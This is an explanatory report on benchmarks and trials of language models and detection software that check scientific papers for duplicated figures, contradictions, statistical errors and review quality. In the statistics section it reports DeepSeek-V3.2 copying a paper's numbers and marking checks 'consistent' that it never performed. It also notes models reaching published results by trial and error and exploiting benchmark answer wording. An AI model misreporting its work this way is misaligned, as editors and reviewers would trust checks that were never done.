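The numbers for look-alikes are calculated from the precision and recall that Cui and colleagues report. All four models caught nearly every copy and differed mainly in how often they mistook a look-alike for a copy. GPT-5.4 made this mistake on almost a third of the look-alikes. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that is small by current standards, was more accurate than GPT-5.4 on this task.

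Pixtral-12B caught 96% of the reused pairs, but its overall accuracy was 52.1%, about the same as guessing, because it called nearly every pair plagiarism, including the look-alikes. Without the look-alikes, the test would have made it seem excellent. A simple similarity score does not solve the problem either. When Cui and colleagues used CLIP, an older model that can measure how alike two images are, the scores for copies and look-alikes overlapped substantially.

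Scores were lower when a model had to identify the kind of reuse, which meant naming both what had been reused, such as a single panel, and every way it had been modified. Claude did this correctly for 51.7% of the pairs. The scoring is strict for real cases, which often combine several modifications, because missing one makes the whole answer wrong. When the team accepted answers that named at least one modification correctly, the average score of all 16 models on real pairs rose from 26.4% to 48.5%.

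In the location task, the model was told that a panel had been reused and had to draw a box around it in each figure. GPT-5.4 placed both boxes correctly in 73.5% of cases and Claude in 64.2%, although Claude was better at deciding whether there was any reuse.

### Why scanning a paper is harder

These results suggest that the best models of early 2026 could recognise most copies when shown the two images together. In SPOT, where models had to find duplications in whole papers, o3 found none and GPT-4.1 found 44% in four attempts. This difference doesn't establish that searching is now the main obstacle, because the models tested in SPOT are about a year older and the images are different. Many pairs in SciFigPlag-Bench involve whole figures or charts, which are probably easier to match than two overlapping photographs of similar cells. Researchers could separate the difficulty of searching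 from that of recognising copies by giving one model SPOT's duplicated panels as pairs, then as complete papers.

A model that is given the pair doesn't have to find it, and it has two other advantages. It is asked to look for reuse, and about half the pairs contain some. A person checking a new paper has to expect reuse in almost none of the pairs.

This makes false alarms a much bigger problem. In a paper with 40 panels and one duplicated pair, most of the other 779 pairs will look nothing alike, such as a bar chart and a photograph, but suppose 50 are as similar as the benchmark's look-alikes. At the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would wrongly flag about four of these 50 and GPT-5.4 about 15. Both would almost certainly catch the real duplication, but only about one in five of Claude's flags and one in 16 of GPT-5.4's would be correct, and none would be correct in a paper with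 no duplicated panels.

One part of the benchmark includes a small search, in which the model saw a suspicious figure and four possible sources and had to pick the right one or answer that there was none. Claude was right 98.1% of the time and GPT-5.4 97.1%. The task may become too hard somewhere between four candidates and the hundreds of pairs in a real paper, but neither benchmark shows where.

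### How specialised tools find copies

Software for finding duplicates handles the search in a different way. A common method is to match interest points:

1. The program picks out distinctive points in each image, such as the corner of a cell or the end of a band.
2. It describes the area around each point with a list of numbers that changes little if someone rotates or enlarges the image.
3. It looks for points in other images with nearly the same numbers.
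4. It reports a match if enough points correspond.

*Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* uses as a baseline a program that discards any pair of images with three or fewer matching points. The program can store the numbers that describe the images in an index and look up close matches, so it doesn't have to compare billions of images one by one.

This method can match points between unrelated images when they contain repetitive features, such as blot bands, that look much alike. *Rescind* (Nandi and Natarajan, 2026) compared several detectors on real images from papers that Bik's team had annotated, using a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance. SIFT, a classic interest-point method, scored 0.14 at finding material shared by two images, and MONet, a neural network designed for biomedical images, scored 0.44.

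Nandi and Natarajan's own detector, Integscan, scored 0.78, and 0.79 on duplications within a single image, where the best earlier method scored 0.57. Its scores fall to about 0.6 when it has to mark the exact pixels. Nandi and Natarajan also built a collection of 581,865 biomedical images, most of them forgeries they made with image-processing software and generative models. They did not test a general-purpose language model as a detector, so their results don't show whether Claude or GPT would do better or worse on the same images.

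### Imagetwin and Proofig in practice

Publishers already use commercial tools of this kind. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) tested Imagetwin for a year from March 2023 (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025, *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*). An image specialist looked at each flag, then overlaid the two images in Photoshop and subtracted one from the other. Identical pixels cancel out, so a true copy shows up as a black area. Only flags that held up in both checks went to the society's ethics team, which contacted the authors.

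The society screened 2,627 accepted manuscripts and confirmed duplications in 248. Many were innocent, such as when authors forgot to replace a placeholder image or reused a control without saying so. The society withdrew its acceptance of only six manuscripts.

Chaturvedi and colleagues report duplications in 3.9% of 6,416 accepted manuscripts and conclude that the rate has not increased since Bik's survey. That total includes manuscripts without images that the software could screen. Among the manuscripts it did screen, the rate was 9.4%, which is the better comparison because Bik's survey also covered only papers likely to contain such images. The higher rate doesn't prove that duplication has become more common, because the software can catch copies that people miss, and the society counted some reused controls that only needed an acknowledgement.

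The pilot also doesn't show how accurate Imagetwin is. Chaturvedi and colleagues do not report how many of its flags the staff rejected, which we would need to calculate its precision, or how many duplications it missed. They mention Proofig, a competing tool that the journal *Science* uses to look for duplicated and manipulated images, but do not report its accuracy.

A comparison by Sholto David, an independent biologist, gives some idea of how much the software misses. For *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports*, a 2023 preprint, David searched one journal's papers for duplications by eye and then with Imagetwin. According to Library Learning Space's *An algorithm that takes just seconds to scan a paper*, the software found almost all of the 63 papers that David had identified, plus 41 that he had missed. David therefore caught about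 six in ten of the 104 papers found by either method, while the software caught nearly all of them.

The true detection rates must be lower for both David and the software, since nobody knows how many duplications both missed. David also judged the software's flags. Rittman, Tatarian and Gabrielson, in *PREreview of A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, point out that using one person at both stages could bias the results, and recommend two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements.

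Aquarius and colleagues found Imagetwin very useful but not sufficient. They spotted some duplications by eye that it did not flag. A scan of a whole PDF could also miss a copy that a scan of one high-resolution figure from it found, or the other way round. Imagetwin can match an image from another paper only if that paper is in its database, so the team also had the company compare all 608 articles with one another. During the ASM pilot, Imagetwin found problems only in photographs and blots, and could not detect reuse in graphs or drawings. Language models may be more useful there, because several models in SciFigPlag-Bench could recognise the same data in a redrawn chart, which has no pixels in common with the original.

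Language models could also use matching software. In both 2026 benchmarks, models had to answer from the images they received. A model that can write and run code could instead crop every panel, run an interest-point program on all 780 pairs and examine only the closest matches at full size. Searching a whole paper would then be more like the pairwise test that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on. The model could also read the captions and methods to judge whether the authors had a good reason to reuse the image, which matching software cannot do. We can infer little from THEMIS and SciFigPlag-Bench scores about how well current models would perform with such tools.

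### Generated figures

Matching doesn't help with newly generated images, because there may be no original to find. In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-generated images. They used 72,965 real scientific figures and 150,807 they had made with image generators from Google and OpenAI. Without retraining, the detectors classified nearly every figure as real. The best one caught about 15% of the generated figures and wrongly flagged 11% of the real ones.

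Retraining on scientific figures greatly improved accuracy under ideal conditions, with the best program averaging 95.6%. But very light JPEG compression of the test images lowered that average to 71.6%. The average gives equal weight to real figures and to those from each of the two generators, so a program that labeled every figure as generated would score 66.7%. With added noise, the best program scored almost exactly that, which suggests it was flagging nearly every real figure as generated.

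The retrained programs also caught fewer figures from generators they had not been trained on. Programs trained on figures from Google's generator caught an average of 83.3% of its figures but only 48.7% of those from OpenAI's. Programs trained on OpenAI's figures caught 87.5% of OpenAI's and 26.1% of Google's. A journal would have to keep retraining its detector as new generators appeared, and the detector would always be somewhat out of date.

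Hu and colleagues did not test language models as detectors, and many of their figures are diagrams and plots from machine-learning papers, which have little in common with blots. In THEMIS, whose generated images came from biomedical papers, GPT-5 correctly answered 44.3% of the questions about those images.

An editor who suspects that a figure was generated can still ask for the original data, as the ASM does when authors cannot explain a duplication. This works even if no program can recognise the image as artificial. It is less reliable against determined fraud, because an author who can generate a convincing figure may also be able to generate the raw file.

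## Contradictions between text, tables and figures

A figure can be genuine and still conflict with the rest of its paper, often because the authors updated one part of the manuscript and forgot another. *To Err Is Human* describes a robotics paper whose main text gives 500 optimisation steps per run, while a table five pages later gives 1,000. In other papers, a caption doesn't fit its plot, or an average is impossible for the stated number of participants.

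Confirming a contradiction usually takes much less expertise than checking a proof. The difficulty is connecting the two conflicting parts of the paper, especially when one is an image. SPOT has only 18 errors of this kind.

### Contradictions that reviewers noticed

*PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) is a larger collection, built from the public peer reviews of ICLR. Authors had fixed most of the contradictions reviewers pointed out by the final PDF, so the collection uses only rejected or withdrawn submissions whose authors had not replied to the reviewers. This cut the pool from 120,329 reviews to 18,009. A language model extracted 6,056 possible contradictions from these reviews, and the first author checked them against the papers and kept 384, from 353 papers. Each had to consist of two conflicting facts that a reader could find in the PDF without deep knowledge of the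 field.

The most common contradictions were within one figure (23.7%) and between a figure and the text (21.9%). In a bar chart of the number of successful attacks on language models, some error bars extended below zero, although a count can't be negative. All the papers are about machine learning, and the set contains only contradictions that a human reviewer had already noticed.

The benchmark has three multiple-choice tasks, each with four options:

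- Identify: choose the statement that describes the contradiction.
- Remedy: choose the change that would fix it.
- Match: given one figure or table, choose the one that conflicts with it. Only 192 of the contradictions involve two such elements.

For the first two tasks, the models received the conflicting parts alone, the full pages containing them, or the whole paper. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the 21 models, all from 2025.

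| Task and material | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM-4.5V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify, conflicting parts | 63.8 | 65.9 | 51.8 |
| Identify, full pages | 58.1 | 54.7 | 45.8 |
| Identify, whole paper | 46.9 | 39.8 | 40.9 |
| Remedy, conflicting parts | 54.4 | 61.2 | 43.2 |
| Remedy, full pages | 51.0 | 51.8 | 35.9 |
| Remedy, whole paper | 41.1 | 36.7 | 33.1 |
| Match | 70.3 | 66.7 | 52.1 |
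| Average | 53.9 | 52.8 | 42.6 |

Guessing would score 25%, and the weakest model averaged 27.8%. Scores fell as the models received more of the paper, but part of that drop may come from how the team supplied it. They gave the models each whole paper as five images, each a collage of several pages, so a 20-page paper had four pages per image. Small print in a figure could easily become illegible. The team tested the effect of resolution, but only on the conflicting parts.

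### Guessing from the answer choices

In pilot tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right description 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, because the length and phrasing of the options revealed the answer. Flash may have been helped by having drafted the options, but other models could exploit the wording too. Eight experienced computer science researchers could not, and scored 27.5% without the paper, close to chance.

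Rewriting the wrong options didn't solve the problem, so Selch and colleagues converted all options into JSON, a format of labelled fields that removes most differences in style. That lowered Flash's blind score to 34.0%. The scores in the table come from this version, but some clues remain, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 37.8% blind.

We can correct for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over the blind score a model achieved once it saw the paper:

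$$R = \frac{\text{score with paper} - \text{blind score}}{100 - \text{blind score}}$$

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, $R$ is 45% when it is given only the conflicting parts. Giving it the whole paper raises its score only from 37.8% to 39.8%, so $R$ is 3%. The human researchers scored 77.5% with the conflicting parts ($R$ = 69%) and 65.0% with the whole paper ($R$ = 52%). However, they answered only 40 questions in each condition, and they could open the original PDF and enlarge its figures.

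### Finding a contradiction without a hint

Every PRISMM-Bench question indicates that a contradiction exists, but an editor with a new manuscript doesn't know whether there is one. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) removed this hint in *When Figures Disagree with Text*. They gave 31 of the benchmark's papers to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked only for a review. In one paper, a caption describes the third of three setups as taking text, but the diagram shows it taking a photograph.

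Of the 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but two model graders accepted only 3.3% as identifying the contradiction. A mention is weak evidence that a model noticed the problem, because in a comparison on 25 of the papers the models mentioned the nearest sound figure or table almost as often. The 3.3% is probably too high. Two of the researchers audited a sample, and both confirmed only 10 of the 19 accepted reviews they could judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 accepted reviews.

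In a later run on the same papers, Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time. Naming the flawed figure, without saying that anything was wrong with it, raised the share of accepted diagnoses from 4.3% to 20.4%, with Claude reaching 45.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.5%. A general instruction to look for contradictions gave 7.0%, a difference from 4.3% that is within the noise. This suggests that the models struggle partly with choosing what to check, although about four in five reviews still missed the contradiction when the prompt named the figure.

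An editor could ask about every figure in turn, so that the model wouldn't have to choose which to examine. The editor would then have more objections to read. When the prompt named the flawed figure, 82% of reviews criticised it, up from 20%, but most of that criticism was about something other than the known contradiction. Some of it may have been justified. The team didn't try prompts that named sound figures, so we don't know how often the models would have claimed to find a contradiction in those.

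Letting the model choose which figures and tables to check didn't work either. The team asked each model for those most central to the paper's claims, then had it check the top three. The diagnosis rate stayed at 4.8%, and the top three included the flawed figure in only 34% of runs. A figure's importance is apparently a poor guide to whether it contains a mistake. Asking for the figures most likely to conflict with the text might work better, but nobody has tried it on these papers.

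The models also needed the images to find some contradictions. In 20 of the papers, the evidence was only in the drawing, and none of the 120 text-only reviews identified the contradiction.

### Impossible means and wrong p-values

Some contradictions need no judgement, because simple arithmetic reveals them. GRIM, a test that Brown and Heathers published in 2017, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), flags averages that are impossible given the sample size. Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 3.48. The 20 answers must add up to a whole number, and the nearest possible totals give

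$$\frac{69}{20} = 3.45, \qquad \frac{70}{20} = 3.50$$

No set of 20 answers can produce a mean of 3.48, so at least one of the reported numbers is wrong. The authors may have miscounted their participants, since 21 answers that total 73 have a mean of 3.476, which rounds to 3.48.

GRIM works best on small samples. With 20 answers, only a fifth of all two-decimal means are possible, so the test would catch about four in five random typing errors. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test catches none. The same happens if 20 people answer five questions each and the paper averages all 100 answers. GRIM also doesn't apply to measurements such as weight, which can take any value.

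Psychologists developed Statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and many fields treat values below 0.05 as significant. Papers usually print the p-value next to the numbers that determine it. Suppose a paper reports "t(28) = 2.20, p = .06". The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size, and 2.20 is the test statistic. Together they give a p-value of about 0.036, so a result reported as non-significant is significant by the usual rule.

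Statcheck can do this only if it recognises the notation. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) argues that it misses most of the test results in the literature, because it reads a narrow range of formats, which authors rarely use in tables. Almost any irregularity in how a result is written makes statcheck skip it. The article recommends against using statcheck at all, which seems too strong. A program that checks only some results can still find real errors, and the article cites a study in which reporting errors declined at journals that had adopted it. But an editor shouldn't take a report with no flags as evidence that the statistics are correct.

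The recalculation can also produce false positives. A one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, halves the p-value in the example to 0.018. A program that assumed a two-sided test would flag this correct value as an error.

### Language models as statistical checkers

A language model can read a result in almost any format, including a table, but it may get the arithmetic wrong. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 20 published medical papers that used chi-square tests, which compare counts between groups. For example, if 30 of 50 treated patients and 20 of 50 untreated patients recover, the statistic is 4.0 and the p-value is about 0.046. The continuity correction, a common adjustment for small samples, would change these to 3.24 and 0.07, so a checker must work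 out which version of the test applies as well as calculate it.

The team used 20 other papers to develop a long prompt. It contained the formulas, rules for choosing between them, and an instruction to report the model's own result if it differed from the paper's. A senior statistician's calculations served as the answer key.

| What the model checked | Errors present | Errors found | False alarms | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
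|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of test (148 items) | 26 | 25 | 0 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| Chi-square value (97 items) | 23 | 21 | 3 | 87.5 | 91.3 |
| P-value (97 items) | 17 | 15 | 1 | 93.8 | 88.2 |

These results are excellent for a model working without a calculator, but they depend on an unusually high error rate. About one in six p-values was wrong. If one in 50 were wrong and the model performed equally well, only about six in ten of its flags would be correct.

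The scores also leave out the model's worst failure, on a paper with 33 results to check in tables that ran over several pages. The model calculated the first results as instructed, then began copying the paper's numbers and marking them "consistent", so an editor reading the output would have seen passed checks that the model had never done. Dong and colleagues excluded the paper because the model repeatedly failed to process it.

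The model seemed to rely on the printed values in other ways too. Its omissions and mistakes were concentrated in a paper where only one of the twelve published pairs of results was correct. During development, it failed to calculate Fisher's exact test, an alternative for small counts, on large datasets and reported the paper's p-value instead. The team changed the prompt so that the model only identified when a paper needed this test, and a person did the calculation with statistical software. For future work, the team proposes deleting the published results before giving the paper to the model, which would be a simple way to prevent copying.

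The model did not save time either. It took a median of 407 seconds per paper, compared with 374 for a person using statistical software, though the person could presumably have done other work while the model ran.

The other evidence on published statistics is thinner. *Comment on Bar-Sela et al* reports that OpenAI's o1 recalculated percentages and p-values from a cancer paper and caught errors that GPT-4o missed. This was a demonstration on one paper, and the prompts included the relevant tables and the names of the statistical tests. Rohaid Ali and Fatima Mirza used language models as a "mathematical spell check" on 120 neurosurgery papers, but *To Err Is Human*, which cites their work as a manuscript in preparation, doesn't report the check's precision. The GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human* found 61.9% of the errors that the researchers had planted in tables and figures. That category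 mixes wrong calculations with faulty captions and conflicts with the text, so the score doesn't measure how well GPT-5 does arithmetic.

### Models that run code

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and anyone can verify the steps behind it. *Beyond fabrication* uses this to argue for a rule-based checker of numbers in AI-written papers, since a language model in that role would itself need checking. But someone still has to supply the right numbers and decide whether a rule applies. For instance, percentages that add up to 140 look like a mistake but can be correct if the survey let people tick several answers.

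The system that Zubeldia and colleagues built divides the work between language models and code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each read the paper and list numerical statements to verify. A further reading confirms the numbers, because a misread digit would cause a false alarm even if the arithmetic were exact. Python code then performs one of eleven kinds of check, such as adding up a table column or comparing a number in the abstract with the one in the main text. Finally, GPT-5.5 reads the whole paper with these results and looks for errors the code can't find, such as a quantity with different values in distant sections.

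None of the eleven checks recalculates a p-value or applies GRIM, but both would be easy to add. The language model would find the statistics wherever they appeared in the paper, which would remove statcheck's main weakness, and could read the methods section to see whether a test was one-sided. Code would then calculate the p-value, which would avoid the risk of the model copying the reported one.

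*sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that has 23 checks and uses a language model even to test whether percentages add up to 100. For figures, a vision model first writes a description, and the later checks use that description. If it omits an arrow that contradicts the caption, those checks cannot detect the error.

The text, tables and figures can all agree and still be wrong, for example if an author accidentally drops half the patients before the analysis. Finding that error requires the data. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes models that write and run code to reproduce a paper's summary tables, regressions and figures from its dataset. The study found this feasible for common methods such as linear regression, but it warns that a model may arrive at the published number by trial and error, using steps that differ from those in the paper.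 An editor would then see a successful replication even though the paper's description of its method was wrong. To rule this out, someone has to compare the model's code with the methods section.

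## Trials with authors and reviewers before publication

An author who receives a flag before submission can check it against the data, the code and their own notes, and can still fix the error. With a benchmark, nobody may know whether a flag is right if the error isn't on the benchmark's list. But a trial on new papers can't measure recall, because there is no list of known errors and any that both the model and the author miss stay hidden. Most of the published results also come from surveys in which authors judged the feedback as a whole, so we can only guess at the precision of individual flags.

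### Google's tool at STOC and ICML

In November 2025, Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors submitting to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Participation was optional, and Woodruff promised authors in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the programme committee would not see the tool's reviews. In January 2026, Google ran a similar programme for ICML. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the tool reviewed about 4,500 papers in under two weeks, taking around half an hour for each.

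The two pilots covered more than 4,700 submissions. Both ran on a version of Gemini 2.5, which is older than the model the tool used when it found 26 of 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT. Jayaram and colleagues report these survey results, in percent:

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97 | 92.1 |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7 | 90.7 |
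| Feedback mostly or all grounded (factual) | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Tool found a theory gap that took over an hour to fix | 11.6 | 35.4 |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | – | 31 |

The 11.6% at STOC is about 14 authors. One had misapplied a mathematical tool for months without noticing. The bug was "embarrassingly simple", but it invalidated the proof, and fixing it meant changing or adding seven to eight pages. STOC reviewers rarely check a whole proof, so they could easily have missed it.

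Some gaps in the table were less serious. Jason Li of Carnegie Mellon University described an error that was easy to fix but took two hours to write up, which would count towards the 11.6%. The question about the hour measures the author's work, so it doesn't distinguish a false theorem from a tedious omission when both take equally long to repair.

Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML's rate was three times as high because its papers are often less rigorous. That seems plausible, since STOC authors specialise in proofs. In the retrospective, the 35.4% covers only authors whose papers contained theory, and the 31% only those whose papers contained experiments, so neither is a share of all ICML respondents.

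The answers about grounding come closest to measuring false alarms. About 44% of the STOC respondents and 35% of the ICML respondents did not call the feedback mostly or wholly factual. Because these are shares of authors, we can't infer from them what share of the flags was wrong. An author who received 20 comments might call the feedback "mostly grounded" whether 12 or 19 of them were right.

The most common complaints were about mistakes over dates and recent work, garbled text from PDFs, and correct proofs flagged as wrong. Jayaram and colleagues say they have dealt with the first two through better search and parsing. The third is harder, because better access to information won't correct a model's faulty reasoning about a proof.

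*Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that over 90% of authors found the feedback helpful despite its false alarms. They filtered out the noise and used the rest as a starting point for their own checks, which shows that false alarms can be little burden to readers who are able to dismiss them.

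### Limits of the author surveys

About 19% of the ICML papers produced a survey response, assuming one response per paper. If theory papers had the same response rate as the others, and none of those without a response had a serious gap, the true rate of serious theory gaps would be about 7% instead of 35.4%. That is an extreme assumption, so the real rate is probably well above 7%, but we can't tell from the survey how far above.

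There was also no comparison group. Authors reread their papers before a deadline anyway, and some would have found the error themselves or with an ordinary chatbot. In *ICML Experimental Program using Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues write that STOC authors consistently found the tool better than public models, but they give no numbers. To measure what the tool adds, organisers could give the feedback to a random half of the authors who want it, then have experts check both groups' final versions.

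NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, is running a randomised experiment of this kind with reviewers. For each paper, a reviewer works without a language model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. No results seem to be out yet.

Google's researchers built the tool, helped run the programmes and reported the surveys, and their figures don't always agree. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff report that 97% of the STOC authors who consented to publication found the feedback helpful, while the later paper gives 92.7%. The difference is much larger for ICML. In the retrospective, 73.3% of 869 respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, compared with 90.7% of 733 in the paper. Those percentages amount to about 637 satisfied authors in the larger group and 665 in the smaller one, so leaving out some of the responses can't explain the gap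 unless many people skipped the question. The lower figure seems safer to use because the retrospective gives the fuller set of responses, and it is still a good result.

Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) surveyed authors before and after they used a model to check their answers to the NeurIPS submission checklist. Over 70% of those who replied afterwards found it useful, though their expectations had been even higher. Authors submitted 234 papers to the assistant, and 539 people answered the first survey but only 78 answered the second.

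Google has since changed the tool. *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, by Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, describes a version for NeurIPS 2026 with better search, meant to reduce hallucinations, and a fuller comparison with related work. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, by Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, gives only one survey result from that round, that 54.4% of respondents reported "an improvement in performance". It is not clear what they were comparing it with. Authors submitting to ICLR 2027 could use a further version in September 2026.

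### Model-written reviews at AAAI-26

Google's feedback went only to the authors, but AAAI, a general AI conference, included model-written reviews in its official review process. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 conference in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 per paper. Each paper also had at least two human reviewers in the first round. The AI reviews were labeled as AI-written and gave no score or recommendation.

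The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. GPT-5 could test calculations in Python and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. In early tests, GPT-5 misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so the team added a second version of each paper with formulas transcribed by another model. Some respondents still complained about misread equations and tables.

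The team collected 5,834 survey responses, each about one review. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than the human ones for accurately identifying technical errors, the largest difference in their favour. But respondents also agreed more strongly that the AI reviews contained technical errors of their own (by 0.22 points) and overemphasised minor issues (by 0.38).

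The overall difference of 0.67 probably overstates the AI reviews' advantage. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and Biswas and colleagues pooled authors with committee members to calculate the difference. If authors rate all reviews more harshly than committee members do, this mix alone would lower the human average. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI. The AI reviews gave no score, so an author with a rejected paper had more reason to resent the human reviewers.

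Of the committee members who rated AI reviews, 46.6% agreed that the review had found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Among authors, 34.4% thought the AI review raised important points that the human reviews had missed, and 37.6% disagreed.

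Invented references, a familiar problem with older models, were very rare. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 randomly chosen reviews and found one real mistake, a paper attributed to the wrong venue.

Because a survey can't measure recall, the team also planted 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for GPT-5 with a single prompt. For correctness errors, the figures were 76.4% and 61.1%. The test included no unaltered papers, so it couldn't measure the false alarm rate. Many of the planted errors were minor. Two people independently checked 35 of them and agreed that 22 were errors a reviewer should report.

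One result supports the idea that a model can detect a flaw and then leave it out of its review. GPT-5 found 53.3% of significance errors in the stage devoted to them, but its final reviews included only 44.8%.

### Scientists rate human and AI criticisms

Authors have a stake in how their own papers are judged. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues instead asked 45 scientists to judge reviews of other people's papers in their own fields. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Of these papers, 38 were in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences.

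The human criticisms came from the journals' published peer reviews. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which received the pre-review manuscript along with any available supplementary files, figures and code. The models could search the web, except for sites that might hold the published paper or its reviews. They may still have seen some of the published papers in training.

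For each criticism, the scientists first decided whether its main point was correct and clearly stated, with instructions to mark it "not correct" if they had even a slight doubt. If it passed, they rated its significance. If it was at least marginally significant, they then judged whether the evidence supported it. Each scientist also picked the best and worst human reviewer of the paper. The last column below gives the share of criticisms that were correct, clearly significant and well supported.

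| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Passed all three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 50.2 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1 | 36.2 |

All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column was too large to attribute to chance.

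The format may partly explain that lead. The models could make at most five criticisms and had to put the most significant first, while the human reviewers averaged almost nine and had no reason to leave out small points. A reviewer who keeps only the five best points should have a higher success rate, although Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter test for the models. The top-rated humans received about twice as many fully positive ratings as GPT-5.2 (544 against 259). But in a later automated test, GPT-5.4 did no worse when it could make 15 criticisms instead of five, so the limit may matter less than expected.

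The scientists' judgements were also somewhat noisy. Two of them independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time. Because most criticisms are correct, two people assigning ratings at random in the same proportions would agree about 80% of the time. The gap of about six points in correctness between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human was only just statistically significant.

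The 86.2% can't be compared with o3's precision of 6.1% on SPOT, because a correct criticism may only ask for another comparison rather than point out an error. Human reviewers are also a weak standard for error detection, because reviewers in the clinical-trial study found only about 27% of the planted errors.

### What each side missed

Twenty-six percent of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, and the scientists rated 81.8% of these as correct. The scientists most often praised the models for checking statistics and methods, such as noticing that a test wrongly assumed the data were independent. They also praised the models for reading code. In a physics paper about neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared the central formula with the authors' program and found that the text didn't make clear which of two versions they had used. The scientist rating the review said they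 don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

The models missed plenty too. Together, the three of them raised only 59.2% of the human criticisms that had passed all three tests. They were better at finding the right part of the paper than at finding the right problem. For 83.0% of all human criticisms, at least one model criticised the same part of the paper, but for only 46.3% did a model make the same criticism. (GPT-5.4 decided which criticisms matched, and Kim and colleagues corrected the totals for its error rate.)

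Many of the models' mistakes came from a lack of knowledge about a field's normal practices. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. That was true, but CERN, the laboratory, keeps such material internally, and a specialist would not expect to see it in the paper. Other objections were false. Claude Opus 4.5 stated that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the methods section gave an equation for doing so. Kim and colleagues attribute these false objections to the models summarising earlier material when their context window fills up, which can lose details.

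Adding more models doesn't make up for these gaps as well as adding people does. Criticisms from two different models matched about six times as often as criticisms from two different people (20.9% of pairs against 3.4%). Replacing all human reviewers with models would therefore narrow the range of problems reported to a journal, though replacing one of three would change it very little. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human ones, which fits their results, but the conclusion is about models from late 2025.

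Their automated benchmark gives some idea of progress since then. A model judges whether each AI criticism passes the three tests, and recall is the share of validated human criticisms that the AI reviewer also raises. With the limit of five criticisms, Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 39.0%, barely above Opus 4.5's 38.4%, and slightly lower precision. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% but a recall of only 26.6%. Raising its limit to 15 increased recall to 42.3%, so it missed some criticisms in the shorter review only because of the limit.

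### The BMJ comparison

Results from medical journals are still preliminary. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, compares reviews by five models with two human reviews of each manuscript. The team includes Sara Schroter, who led the 2008 trial of planted errors at the BMJ. The plan covers 200 submissions to four BMJ journals, but the published figures come from only five submissions, with 25 model reviews and 10 human ones. No fuller results seem to have appeared.

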